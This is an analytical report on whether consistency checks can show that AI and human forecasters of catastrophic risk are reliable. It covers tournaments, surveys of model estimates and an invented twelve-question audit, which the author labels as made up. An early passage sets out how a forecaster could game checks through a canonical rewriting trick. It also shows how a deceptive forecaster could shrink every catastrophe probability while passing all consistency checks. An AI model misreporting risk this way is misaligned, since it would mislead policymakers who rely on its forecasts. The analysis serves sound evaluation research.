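A consistency check is evidence about a forecaster only if good forecasters are more likely to pass than bad ones. Suppose half of the available AI forecasters are good. If 60% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones pass a check in separate sessions, a forecaster that passes has a 75% chance of being good. Now suppose the questions appear together, and 99% of the good ones and 95% of the bad ones pass. A forecaster that passes then has a 51% chance of being good, and the check has told us almost nothing. (These rates are invented for the example.)

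Training on the measure can have the same effect. A measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it, which economists call Goodhart's law. Paleka and colleagues draw this lesson from ArbitrageForecaster, which did well on the checks it corrected for but did not become reliably more accurate. A model in training has far more freedom than ArbitrageForecaster to find easy ways to pass. It could learn to rewrite every question into a standard form, removing words like "not", and to answer only that form. It would then pass negation and paraphrase checks even in separate sessions, however bad its answer to the standard question was.

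A forecaster that wants to mislead has an even easier task. Suppose it believes that there is a 4% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2050 and a 10% chance by 2100, but wants to make the danger look smaller. It can take its honest probability distribution, multiply the weight of every possible future with a catastrophe by $\lambda = 0.1$, and rescale the total to 100%. Its stated chance of a catastrophe by 2100 becomes

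$$\frac{\lambda p}{\lambda p+(1-p)}=\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.90}\approx 1.1\%,$$

and its chance by 2050 becomes about 0.4%. The altered weights are still a probability distribution, so the answers pass every consistency check that anybody could devise, including the conditional ones.

The forecaster doesn't even have to lie very often. It can leave unchanged its forecasts of what would cause a catastrophe if one happened, what the world will look like if none does, and anything unrelated to catastrophe, such as next month's inflation. Checking its record on short-run questions would therefore not expose it. None of the experiments above involved a model that was trying to mislead, as far as the results show. But consistency cannot reassure us that a forecaster is honest, because one that keeps track of its lies can also give consistent answers.

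### Making the checks harder to game

The simplest way to keep consistency informative is to ask each question in a separate session, as Paleka et al. and Andrews and Sarkar did. This works only if the forecaster has no memory of the other sessions, which may become harder to guarantee. Filbry et al. recommend that AI systems that do science keep an explicit record of their beliefs to stay consistent between conversations. Such a record would be useful to a scientist, but an evaluator would have to erase or withhold it before testing.

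Another precaution is to hide which checks will count. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random for each question, which would also reduce the computation needed to train on many checks. It would be safer still to leave some *types* of check out of training and use them only for evaluation. The version of ArbitrageForecaster that had nearly stopped violating negation failed 96% of conditional checks, up from 88%, so a test on conditional checks would have exposed the problem immediately. Yuan and colleagues have not tested their supervising model this way, since they trained and evaluated it on the same three kinds of relation, none of them conditional.

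The second AI model that Andrews suggested, which looks for questions the forecaster is likely to fail, would also help. Paleka and colleagues propose using such a model in training, where it would keep producing new checks as the forecaster learns to pass the old ones. This would make it harder for the forecaster to pass by learning a few tricks. The second model could generate questions that describe a catastrophe in unusual terms, or that reach it through a long chain of conditions, to test whether the forecaster's standard answer still fits.

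These precautions make it harder for a forecaster to pass consistency checks without a single underlying probability distribution. They don't help when that distribution is wrong or dishonest. The better they work, the larger the share of the remaining error that must be consistent bias.

### Should developers train for self-consistency?

Some researchers want to train models to be consistent despite these problems. Pres and colleagues (2026) call for this in the title of a position paper, *It's time to optimize LLMs for self-consistency*. Andrews and Sarkar cite that paper among proposals to reward a model for a group of answers instead of one answer at a time. They suggest including their arbitrage profit measure in such a reward. Developers can calculate it exactly without knowing any outcomes, whereas they often rely on a second model's imperfect judgment of which answers are good. Since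 GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly consistent when it saw all 14 events, Andrews and Sarkar think training could encourage models to consider related events even when a user asks about only one.

There are good practical reasons to train AI systems for consistency. A government that asks an AI system for the overall risk and the risk with and without a treaty cannot use three numbers that contradict each other. The training would also remove some real errors.

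But every consistent set of answers gets the same reward, however inaccurate, so training also needs something that favors true answers. Yuan and colleagues used outcomes for this. Their version without the consistency penalty was just as accurate, so on present evidence the penalty makes forecasts easier to use but not more accurate.

Once a developer has rewarded a model for passing consistency checks, an evaluator can no longer treat a pass as a sign that the model understands the world well. Developers could limit this problem by correcting the forecasts afterwards instead of retraining the forecaster. An evaluator would collect the raw answers in separate sessions, publish how inconsistent they are, and only then reconcile the numbers for people who need to use them. The supervising model suits this approach because it leaves GPT-5.1 unchanged.

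## Human long-range forecasts and expert estimates of catastrophic risk

Some forecasts that people made decades in advance can now be checked against what happened. Checking them could show whether anything measurable early on, such as expertise, consistency or a good short-run record, correlates with accuracy 25 years later. If nothing does, it is hard to justify trusting one expert's estimate of catastrophic risk over another's.

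### A thin historical record

In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy reviewed the evidence on how accurate forecasts of ten years or more have been. His review, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concludes that past exercises teach us little. Many forecasts were too vague to judge. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but didn't say how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned to check it found two sources, but neither had a figure for that year. Few exercises had a baseline for comparison, so a forecaster could look good by predicting only easy things.

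Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, and those who did often used words like "possibly" and "likely". Researchers can't calculate a Brier score from such words or check whether they are consistent, because they have no numerical values to add up. For most of the historical record, researchers therefore can't find out whether the more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

### Nuclear powers and borders after 25 years

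The best exception is a set of probabilities that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected from specialists in world politics in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, after the last deadline passed in 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede.

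Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly, but not so slowly that "no change" is always right. They classed participants who had worked or written on a subject as experts on it, and compared them with the other participants, who were also highly educated. The table gives average Brier scores. The last two columns show the scores from assigning every question the same probability, either the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance, or 0%.

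| Subject | Years ahead | Experts | Non-experts | True frequency | Always 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear powers | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear powers | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The experts showed some skill at forecasting nuclear proliferation 25 years ahead. For countries that became declared nuclear powers, the experts' 25-year forecasts had averaged 72%, compared with 52% for the non-experts. For countries that didn't, the averages were 9% and 13%. The experts had no advantage in forecasts about borders, although both groups still beat the two simple rules there.

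The result for nuclear powers is based on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The statistical test treats 126 combinations of country and deadline as separate observations, but a forecaster who was right about Pakistan at 10 years was usually right at 25 years for the same reason. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and call the study a proof of concept. It shows that forecasters can have skill over decades on some subjects, though those subjects can't be identified from a forecaster's professional title.

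### Were the more consistent forecasters more accurate?

The study also comes close to testing this report's question on a 25-year horizon. However, all the forecasters received a reminder that an event can't have a lower probability by a later deadline, so their forecasts unsurprisingly tended to rise with time.

Tetlock and colleagues therefore used a more demanding standard. If an event has a constant chance $f$ of happening in each five-year period, its chance of happening within $T$ periods is

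$$1-(1-f)^T.$$

A forecaster who gives 20% for five years should then give 36% for 10 years and 67% for 25. The actual forecasts for 10 and 25 years differed from this formula by 8 percentage points on average. They differed by 10 points from the sum of the risks for the separate periods, so the formula describes them slightly better than simple addition does.

The paper has only weak evidence for the claim in its discussion that the top forecasters were also the more logical ones. It compares experts on nuclear weapons with everyone else rather than comparing individuals, and in the regression, expertise had no significant effect on how well people's forecasts fitted the formula ($p = 0.31$). The scale moved in steps of ten points, and 65% of all the forecasts were zero. A forecaster who gives 0% for five, ten and 25 years fits the formula perfectly without any skill at compounding risks.

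The formula is also not strictly a consistency check. Someone who answers 20%, 50% and 80% departs from it by 13.5 points, but she is consistent if she thinks the danger will grow. Answers from 47 people to rapid-fire questions on an 11-point scale can't settle whether consistency predicts accuracy over decades. Researchers would need old probabilities for logically related questions, and enough forecasters to correlate consistency violations with accuracy scores.

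### How a good record can mislead

The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war, including over periods that have not ended yet.

| Chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat | Experts on nuclear weapons | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| Within 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| Within 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| Within 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such war happened by 2022, so the experts have the better scores for the first two deadlines. But if one had broken out before 2007, the experts' average Brier score over those two deadlines would have been worse than the others', at 0.85 compared with 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues call this a cautionary tale, since any group that considers a disaster less likely will look better until the disaster happens. The 25 years without such a war favor the experts only slightly, by a factor of less than 1.1, since they had given that outcome an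 89% chance and the others 82%.

The two groups give nearly the same numbers for 2047 and 2097, so trusting the experts more because of their record would make little difference to the estimates.

### A tournament about the end of the world

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 80 *superforecasters*, who had excellent records on questions that resolve within about two years, and 89 experts, most of whom studied AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other dangers. They made forecasts, explained them to their teammates, debated, and revised their numbers. Those who persuaded others earned money.

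Rewarding accuracy was difficult for questions about 2050 and 2100, so the organizers used *reciprocal scoring*, in which a forecaster also predicts what the other participants will say and earns more for doing so accurately. The idea is that people who can't coordinate, and who expect others to look for the truth, will do best by looking for it themselves.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, defined as an event killing more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Extinction here includes a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

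Individual estimates differed much more than these medians do. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Among the superforecasters who didn't answer exactly zero, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest.

Months of argument changed few minds. Participants have suggested mundane reasons. They argued in written comments, often waited days for a reply, and had dozens of questions to cover. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The groups also came from different circles. Of the experts, 42% had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about existential risk, but only 9% of the superforecasters had. Better discussions might have brought the groups closer, but their estimates still differed by a factor of about eight even though participants had read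 each other's best arguments and were paid to find the truth.

The forecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave lower risk estimates than the rest of their group. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at this task gave a median of about 0.09% for AI extinction by 2100. It is unclear whether their estimates deserve more trust, because there is some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also accurate about the near future, but none yet about distant events. The superforecasters' advantage at the task also came from predicting other superforecasters. Members of this small community have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so they may just know each other's views.

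### Did the next three years show who was right?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, on subjects including AI benchmarks, bioweapons, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that people's accuracy on these questions did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk.

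This is almost no evidence about whether the two camps are equally credible, because they had mostly made the same short-run forecasts. When the organizers compared the participants who were most and least worried about AI, they found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators. The most worried participants gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

Suppose the worried camp gives every short-run indicator a 35% chance and the skeptical camp gives it 30%. Even if the worried camp's numbers are exactly right, the answers to 38 independent questions will typically favor it by a factor of only about 1.25. A factor of ten would take about 400 questions. Even that would show only that the worried camp understands the short-run indicators better, not that it is right about extinction.

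The camps did differ on some questions. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert expected $65 million. Rough outside estimates put the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at around $60 million. But someone who forecasts AI spending correctly can still be wrong about whether AI will kill everyone. Future tournaments would be more informative if they included questions on which the camps' long-run disagreement leads them to make very different short-run forecasts. Such questions may not exist, though. If the worried camp expects AI systems to look safe until shortly before a catastrophe, it will also predict uneventful years until then, as the skeptics do.

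### Experts contradict themselves too

People's estimates of catastrophic risk often fail the kinds of consistency checks that earlier sections applied to language models. One participant in the tournament remembered teammates giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050. Larger studies show similar but less obvious inconsistencies.

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. The survey asked other researchers when machines would be able to take over every *occupation*, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second milestone should come no later than the first. The question about occupations may lead people to picture the hardest job they can think of, but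 we still don't know which date respondents would defend if they saw both.

The survey's questions about risk have a similar problem. Some researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity (Kauk later asked language models nearly the same question). Others estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. But the median was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second.

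The group's answers were inconsistent, although no individual had to contradict herself, because each researcher saw only one of the questions. If everyone in a group gives the narrower outcome no higher a probability than the broader one, the median for the narrower outcome can't be higher either. Chance differences between the two samples could explain some of the gap, especially as people like round numbers and a small change of opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Even so, an estimate that doubles when someone adds a detail is a poor basis for arguing about whether the risk is 5% or 10%.

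Metaculus' questions about catastrophe are harder to judge. At one point, forecasters put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 0.3%, while a series of linked questions implied a 12% chance that the world's population would fall by more than 95% by then (3.7% using Metaculus' own weighted prediction). These estimates don't directly contradict each other, because a fall of more than 95% could still leave a few hundred million people alive.

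We can connect them with the conditional question from the beginning of this report. Forecasters gave extinction a 29% chance if the population falls below 400 million, about 5% of today's. Multiplying gives 12% × 29% = 3.5%, or 1.1% with the weighted prediction, both well above 0.3%. Part of the gap could come from the dates, since the forecasts were recorded at different times and the conditional question allows 20 years after the population falls, a period that may extend past 2100. Part could also come from different groups of forecasters, since few people answered the conditional question.

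Medians can fail this check even when everybody is consistent. Take three forecasters who estimate the chance of a collapse, the chance of extinction if there is a collapse, and the chance of both:

| | Collapse | Extinction if collapse | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Bob | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Carla | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 5% |

Each person's answers satisfy the product rule, but the medians imply 25% rather than 5%. To find out whether the forecasters themselves are inconsistent, an evaluator should therefore check each person's answers before combining them. Checks that compare only two deadlines, or a broader outcome with a narrower one, don't have this problem.

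### Percentages or odds

The largest inconsistency appears when people express small probabilities in different formats. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered in percentages. Another group saw examples of very unlikely events and then answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000". Their median was less than one in ten million, about six orders of magnitude lower.

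The second group's instructions differed in two ways, so the examples may matter more than the odds. Either way, most people apparently have no number in mind for such questions. They feel that extinction is unlikely and pick an answer that looks low on the scale they are given, such as 5% on a scale from 0% to 100%.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking for himself, said he expected a smaller effect among experts, who had thought about the subject before, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the tournament didn't test it. If changing the format moved experts' answers by one order of magnitude instead of six, the effect would still be as large as the gap between AI experts and superforecasters.

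A paraphrase check for consistency could detect this error if the evaluator asked the same person the question in both formats. If everyone answers every question in percentages, the format biases the answers consistently, so the check would not detect it.

### Should governments use these numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use such probabilities to set policy. They say a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons, and a probability isn't a reason. For example, if two strangers announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask how they knew.

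Forecasters can give reasons for their estimates of asteroid risk because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such theory and no useful reference class for AI, so they think estimates of AI risk rest only on personal judgment. Someone who judges horses without a theory can still earn trust by winning bets, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that someone who forecasts extinction can earn trust through a track record, even on other questions.

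They support this with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows it too, but never says less than 1%, so she overestimates every risk below that. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, one would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that F gets the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that overestimating rare risks is undetectable in practice.

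This overstates the difficulty, because F and G answer different questions in their example, and chance outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the chance variation cancels out. Under the same assumptions, about a hundred thousand questions are then enough for the Brier score, or about a thousand if all of them concern events with a true probability below 1%. Large errors can be detected with even fewer questions. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, she expects about three of them to happen, and almost certainly none will.

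Researchers can test whether a person exaggerates rare risks in general, but hardly anyone has, because forecasting tournaments avoid questions with nearly certain answers. Such a test would not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection, that a person who is good at forecasting rare floods and bankruptcies may still know nothing about superintelligent AI.

They also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. If they had to use the tournament's numbers, they would choose the superforecasters' estimates over the AI experts'. The later finding that both groups were equally accurate in the short run weakens the case for this preference.

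### Uncertainty in both directions

A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small. The essay also claims that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, but it is unclear how anyone could know this if nobody can estimate the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate part of the objection in a footnote. They say that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit people's freedom, so they examine only reasons why the estimates might be too high. This is a defensible principle of government, but it doesn't lower the risk, and a government that decides not to act still exposes people to whatever risk there is.

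Expected values partly support the objection. If an official finds 0.01% and 10% equally believable, the average is about 5%, nearly all of it from the higher figure. If she gives the higher figure a weight of only one in ten, the average is still about 1%, so her uncertainty doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. But the average depends almost entirely on the weight she gives the higher figure, and nobody has been able to show what that weight should be.

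Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know what a policy would change, as with the treaty in the section on conditional questions. If astronomers were sure to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but that wouldn't mean they could stop looking for asteroids. A 3% or 0.38% chance of extinction from AI likewise takes into account whatever precautions the forecaster expects people to take, so neither number is the risk if people did nothing.

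The two sides agree more than their dispute suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible. The first reader accepts this but also wants the policies to help if the risk is high. The case for a policy that meets both conditions doesn't depend on whose estimate is right. The hard cases are policies with large downsides, such as a long pause in AI development, which may be justified if the risk is 3% but not if it is 0.01%.

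### Two consistent camps

The tournament's medians for extinction from AI at three dates show how little consistency can do to settle such cases:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Ratio | 200 | 37 | 8 |

Each row could come from a single, perfectly consistent forecaster.

Converted to yearly risks, the experts' medians imply about 0.04% a year both before and after 2050. The superforecasters' medians imply about 0.001% a year before 2050 and 0.007% afterwards. The superforecasters put most of the risk in the second half of the century, perhaps because they expected powerful AI to arrive later.

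A survey after the tournament lets us test this explanation. Among those who answered it, the median risk of extinction from AI by 2100 had been 2% for experts and 0.225% for superforecasters, a ratio of nine. Asked to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, experts gave a median risk of extinction by 2100 of 6% and superforecasters 1%. Asked to assume instead that AI drives economic growth of at least 15% in one year, they gave medians of 3% and 1%. The ratio falls to six or three, so disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive explains part of the gap. The rest is disagreement about what such AI would do, which checking the arithmetic cannot resolve. These figures come from fewer than 25 experts, and the wording of "extinction" changed slightly between the surveys, so the exact ratios mean little.

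Giving more weight to consistent forecasters can improve pooled forecasts when people's errors are random, but it would not reconcile the two camps if both were equally consistent. A policymaker could average their estimates of 3% and 0.38%. The ordinary average is 1.7%, and the geometric average, which suits numbers that differ by large factors, is 1.1%. Either average could also belong to a perfectly consistent set of forecasts.

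## AI-generated estimates of catastrophic AI risk: survey results and a worked audit

People who study AI risk give estimates that differ by large factors, but most language models answer about 10%. To judge how much weight to give this agreement, we need to know which questions the models answered and which ones nobody asked them.

### One question, 241 models

Kauk took the question word for word from the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers and put it to models from 33 developers. Each model gave a probability, a 90% interval around it, the most likely primary cause and a short explanation. Every model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings.

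The models' median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the researchers who had answered the same question gave estimates between 0% and 70%. The researchers' answers had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, five times that of the models.

More expensive models gave higher estimates. For an otherwise typical model, the fitted estimate rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 13.2% at $16. Kauk uses price as a rough stand-in for capability. More capable models may assess the risk more accurately, or their estimates may reflect more of what worried people write about it, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

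Newer models gave estimates that were closer together than those of older models, but not higher. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among the older half of the models and 3.4 among the newer half. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates, though the upper end of the 90% interval was 2.7 points higher at the maximum reasoning setting than at the medium one.

Loss of control over AI was listed as the most likely primary cause in 88% of the model's answers. That figure is the share of answers that ranked it first, not the probability that it would be the primary cause. If every answer attributed 40% of the risk to loss of control and 20% to each of the three other causes, loss of control would rank first in 100% of answers.

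### Agreement, repeatability and consistency

Three properties could make a set of answers look reliable. Models *agree* if different models give similar answers to the same question. A model is *repeatable* if it gives similar answers when someone asks it the same question again. It is *consistent* if its answers to related questions don't contradict each other. A model that always answers 10% for a catastrophe and 70% for no catastrophe is repeatable but inconsistent, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

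Kauk measured agreement and repeatability. The survey contained no logically related questions, so we can't tell from it whether any of the 241 models would pass even a negation check.

For repeatability, Kauk used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between models and settings instead of chance differences between runs. It was 0.54 for a single run and 0.85 for the average of five. The second figure follows from the first, because averaging $k$ runs turns a reliability of $r$ into

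$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}=\frac{5\times 0.54}{1+4\times 0.54}\approx 0.85.$$

These figures describe how well one can tell models apart, so they look poor when the models are close together. For someone using an answer, the noise in percentage points is more useful. Combining the reliability of 0.85 with the spread of 4.6 points between models, I estimate that a single answer typically differs from the model's own long-run average by about four points, and an average of five answers by a little under two. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover slightly different sets of answers. A person who asks once and gets 10% could easily have got 6% or 14%.

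Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks because they learned from overlapping text. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes estimates from language models as "simply a reflection of the data and refinement provided during training". In Kauk's survey, 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and more models may have relied on these sources without saying so.

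If the errors of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ models together are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, Kauk's 241 models are worth two. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they are worth fewer than ten.

We can't estimate $\rho$ from the answers. Suppose each model's answer is the true risk plus an error shared by all the models and an error of its own. The spread between models depends only on their own errors, so it would be 4.6 points whether the shared error were zero or 20 points. Dividing 4.6 by the square root of 241 gives a standard error of 0.3 points for the models' average answer, but we don't know the risk that precisely.

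The growing agreement among newer models is ambiguous in the same way. They could be converging on the truth, or their training data could contain more of the same published estimates. Future models may also learn from Kauk's paper, whose title states its finding. Kauk suggests testing whether models still give similar estimates when trained without the published ones, which would be far more informative than surveying another 241 models.

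### Other wordings, other numbers

Kauk used a single English prompt, and less formal evidence suggests that the wording matters. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, a company had six models choose from a list of answers and then debate their choices. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its vote for a 10% risk of extinction partly because it was the most popular answer among the other models and "aligns closely with expert surveys like AI Impacts".

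In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, three of five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, chose 26–50% for the risk from AI. Opper also polled six models about human extinction, and four, including Claude Opus 4.6, chose 25%. These polls are small and informal, and the models had to choose from listed options. The answers don't necessarily contradict each other, since a catastrophe need not mean extinction. But both are well above 10%, so they don't suggest a settled estimate of 10%.

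The conversation before the question can also affect the answer. *Claude estimates 30-50% likelihood x-risk*, a forum post about an earlier model, reports an estimate that Claude gave at the end of a long discussion. In a new session that began with an excerpt from that discussion, Claude would not give a number.

### Panels of simulated experts

Some researchers use language models to estimate smaller parts of AI risk, such as how much AI helps criminals carry out cyberattacks. They often borrow the *Delphi method*, in which experts give estimates and reasons separately, read an anonymous summary of the others' answers, and then revise. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts with five copies of a model, each told to act as a different specialist.

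Lorenz and Fritz could not check the risk estimates against outcomes, so they tested the method on related quantities that they could check. They gave the panel the success rates of all but one of a group of AI agents on a set of hacking tasks and asked for the missing rate. Across three sets of tasks, the estimates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the tasks, the correlation became negative on two of the three sets, which shows that the models had been using prior information about the agents.

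This is better evidence than agreement, because a panel that made up its numbers would have failed the test. But predicting one agent's score from the scores of similar agents is much easier than predicting whether AI will disempower humanity, and nobody has data on similar civilizations to run a leave-one-out test of that prediction.

Panels simulated by a single model also have little diversity. In the first round, two simulated specialists running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same specialist running on two different models differed by 4.8. After discussion, the difference between specialists on the same model fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models fell only to 4.4. Five specialists who run on the same model and agree after a discussion are therefore close to one opinion. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025)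 proposes taking the arithmetic mean over such simulated experts, which reduces the noise between them but leaves whatever bias the underlying model has.

Some of these estimates fail an ordering check. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 act as five cybersecurity experts and estimate how much increasingly capable AI would help attackers. The prompt stated that the AI could do the hardest task shown and every easier one. But for some parts of an attack, the simulated experts expected less help from the more capable AI. The human experts' combined estimate of the risk rose with each increase in AI capability.

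This failure violates the assumption that an attacker is never worse off with a more capable assistant. It doesn't violate the laws of probability, which allow a risk to fall as capability rises. The assumption is hard to dispute here, but it would be easier to dispute if better AI also helped defenders.

Lorenz and Fritz found that their panels of simulated experts estimated much lower ransom payments than human experts did. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. Most of the simulated experts had started from the product, $165,000, which is the average over all victims. When Lorenz and Fritz asked explicitly for the payment among victims who pay, most of the gap disappeared. An evaluator who finds an apparent inconsistency should therefore read the model's reasons and try a clearer question before concluding that the model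 has contradicted itself.

### Twelve questions for an invented forecaster

The hypothetical example below shows what a consistency audit would add to a survey like Kauk's. An evaluator asked an AI forecaster the twelve questions below, each in a separate session, and averaged the answers from five runs. I invented the forecaster and all its answers.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will there be an AI catastrophe by 2100? | 10% |
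| Will 2100 arrive without an AI catastrophe? | 88% |
| Will advanced AI exist by 2100? | 90% |
| Catastrophe, if advanced AI exists by 2100 | 15% |
| Catastrophe, if it does not | 1% |
| Catastrophe whose primary cause is loss of control | 8% |
| Catastrophe whose primary cause is competition between developers or states | 4% |
| Catastrophe whose primary cause is malicious use | 3% |
| Catastrophe whose primary cause is organizational failure | 2% |
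| Will governments adopt an AI treaty? | 30% |
| Catastrophe, if they adopt it | 8% |
| Catastrophe, if they do not | 12% |

Every question must use the same definition of catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people who quote a probability of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include lesser disasters. A model that switches between these meanings will fail consistency checks even if it hasn't contradicted itself. Here, "catastrophe" means human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, as in Kauk's question, and the deadline is 2100.

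The word "primary" also matters because a catastrophe can have only one primary cause, so the four probabilities in the audit can't add up to more than 10%. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, published probabilities that various dangers will kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. Those probabilities can add up to more than the probability that any of the dangers happens, because one catastrophe can count under several of them. For example, an AI-designed biological weapon used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and the world war.

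### Scoring the violations

We now have five estimates of the same risk. The direct answer is 10%. The answer for no catastrophe implies 12%. The answers about advanced AI imply

$$0.90\times 0.15+0.10\times 0.01=0.136,$$

the four causes add up to 17%, and the answers about the treaty imply 0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 12% = 10.8%.

Paleka and colleagues calculate the log-market arbitrage score of the expected evidence check numerically, but their formula for the conditional check also works here, where $h$ is the stated probability and $m$ is the probability implied by the other answers. For the negation check, $m$ is one minus the forecast for the negation. The four causes need a separate calculation because a trader can bet on each of them. The table also gives the frequentist measure, which I extended to the four causes the way Paleka and colleagues treat other sums.

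| Check | Stated risk | Implied risk | Log-market score | Frequentist measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 10% | 12% | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| With and without advanced AI | 10% | 13.6% | 0.003 | 0.08 |
| Four causes | 10% | 17% | 0.010 | 0.14 |
| With and without the treaty | 10% | 10.8% | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| *Threshold for failure* | | | *0.01* | *0.129* |

The forecaster easily passes three checks and narrowly fails the fourth, although its answers about the causes imply a risk 1.7 times its direct estimate.

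To judge whether a violation is real or just noise, suppose the averages of five runs are about as noisy as Kauk's, so that a 10% answer has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and that noise is proportional to the size of the risk. The gap is then about 0.7 standard deviations in the negation check, 1.2 for advanced AI and 0.3 for the treaty, and chance could easily produce all three. The gap for the causes is about 2.8 standard deviations, so it probably reflects how the forecaster thinks about the causes one at a time. An evaluator could confirm this by running each question another twenty times.

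### Reconciling the answers

The trader's final prices in the log-market calculation give a better single estimate than a crude average of the stated and implied risks, because the calculation adjusts all twelve answers together until they are consistent. The risk becomes 12.4% and the chance of no catastrophe 87.6%. The risk if advanced AI exists falls from 15% to 13.7%, and the risks from the four causes fall to 5.9%, 2.9%, 2.2% and 1.4%.

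The decimal in 12.4% suggests more precision than the method has. The same calculation would have given 11.5% if the evaluator had not asked about the causes, and 11.0% with only the first two questions. These differences come entirely from the choice of questions. Dividing the catastrophe into more causes would probably have raised the estimate further.

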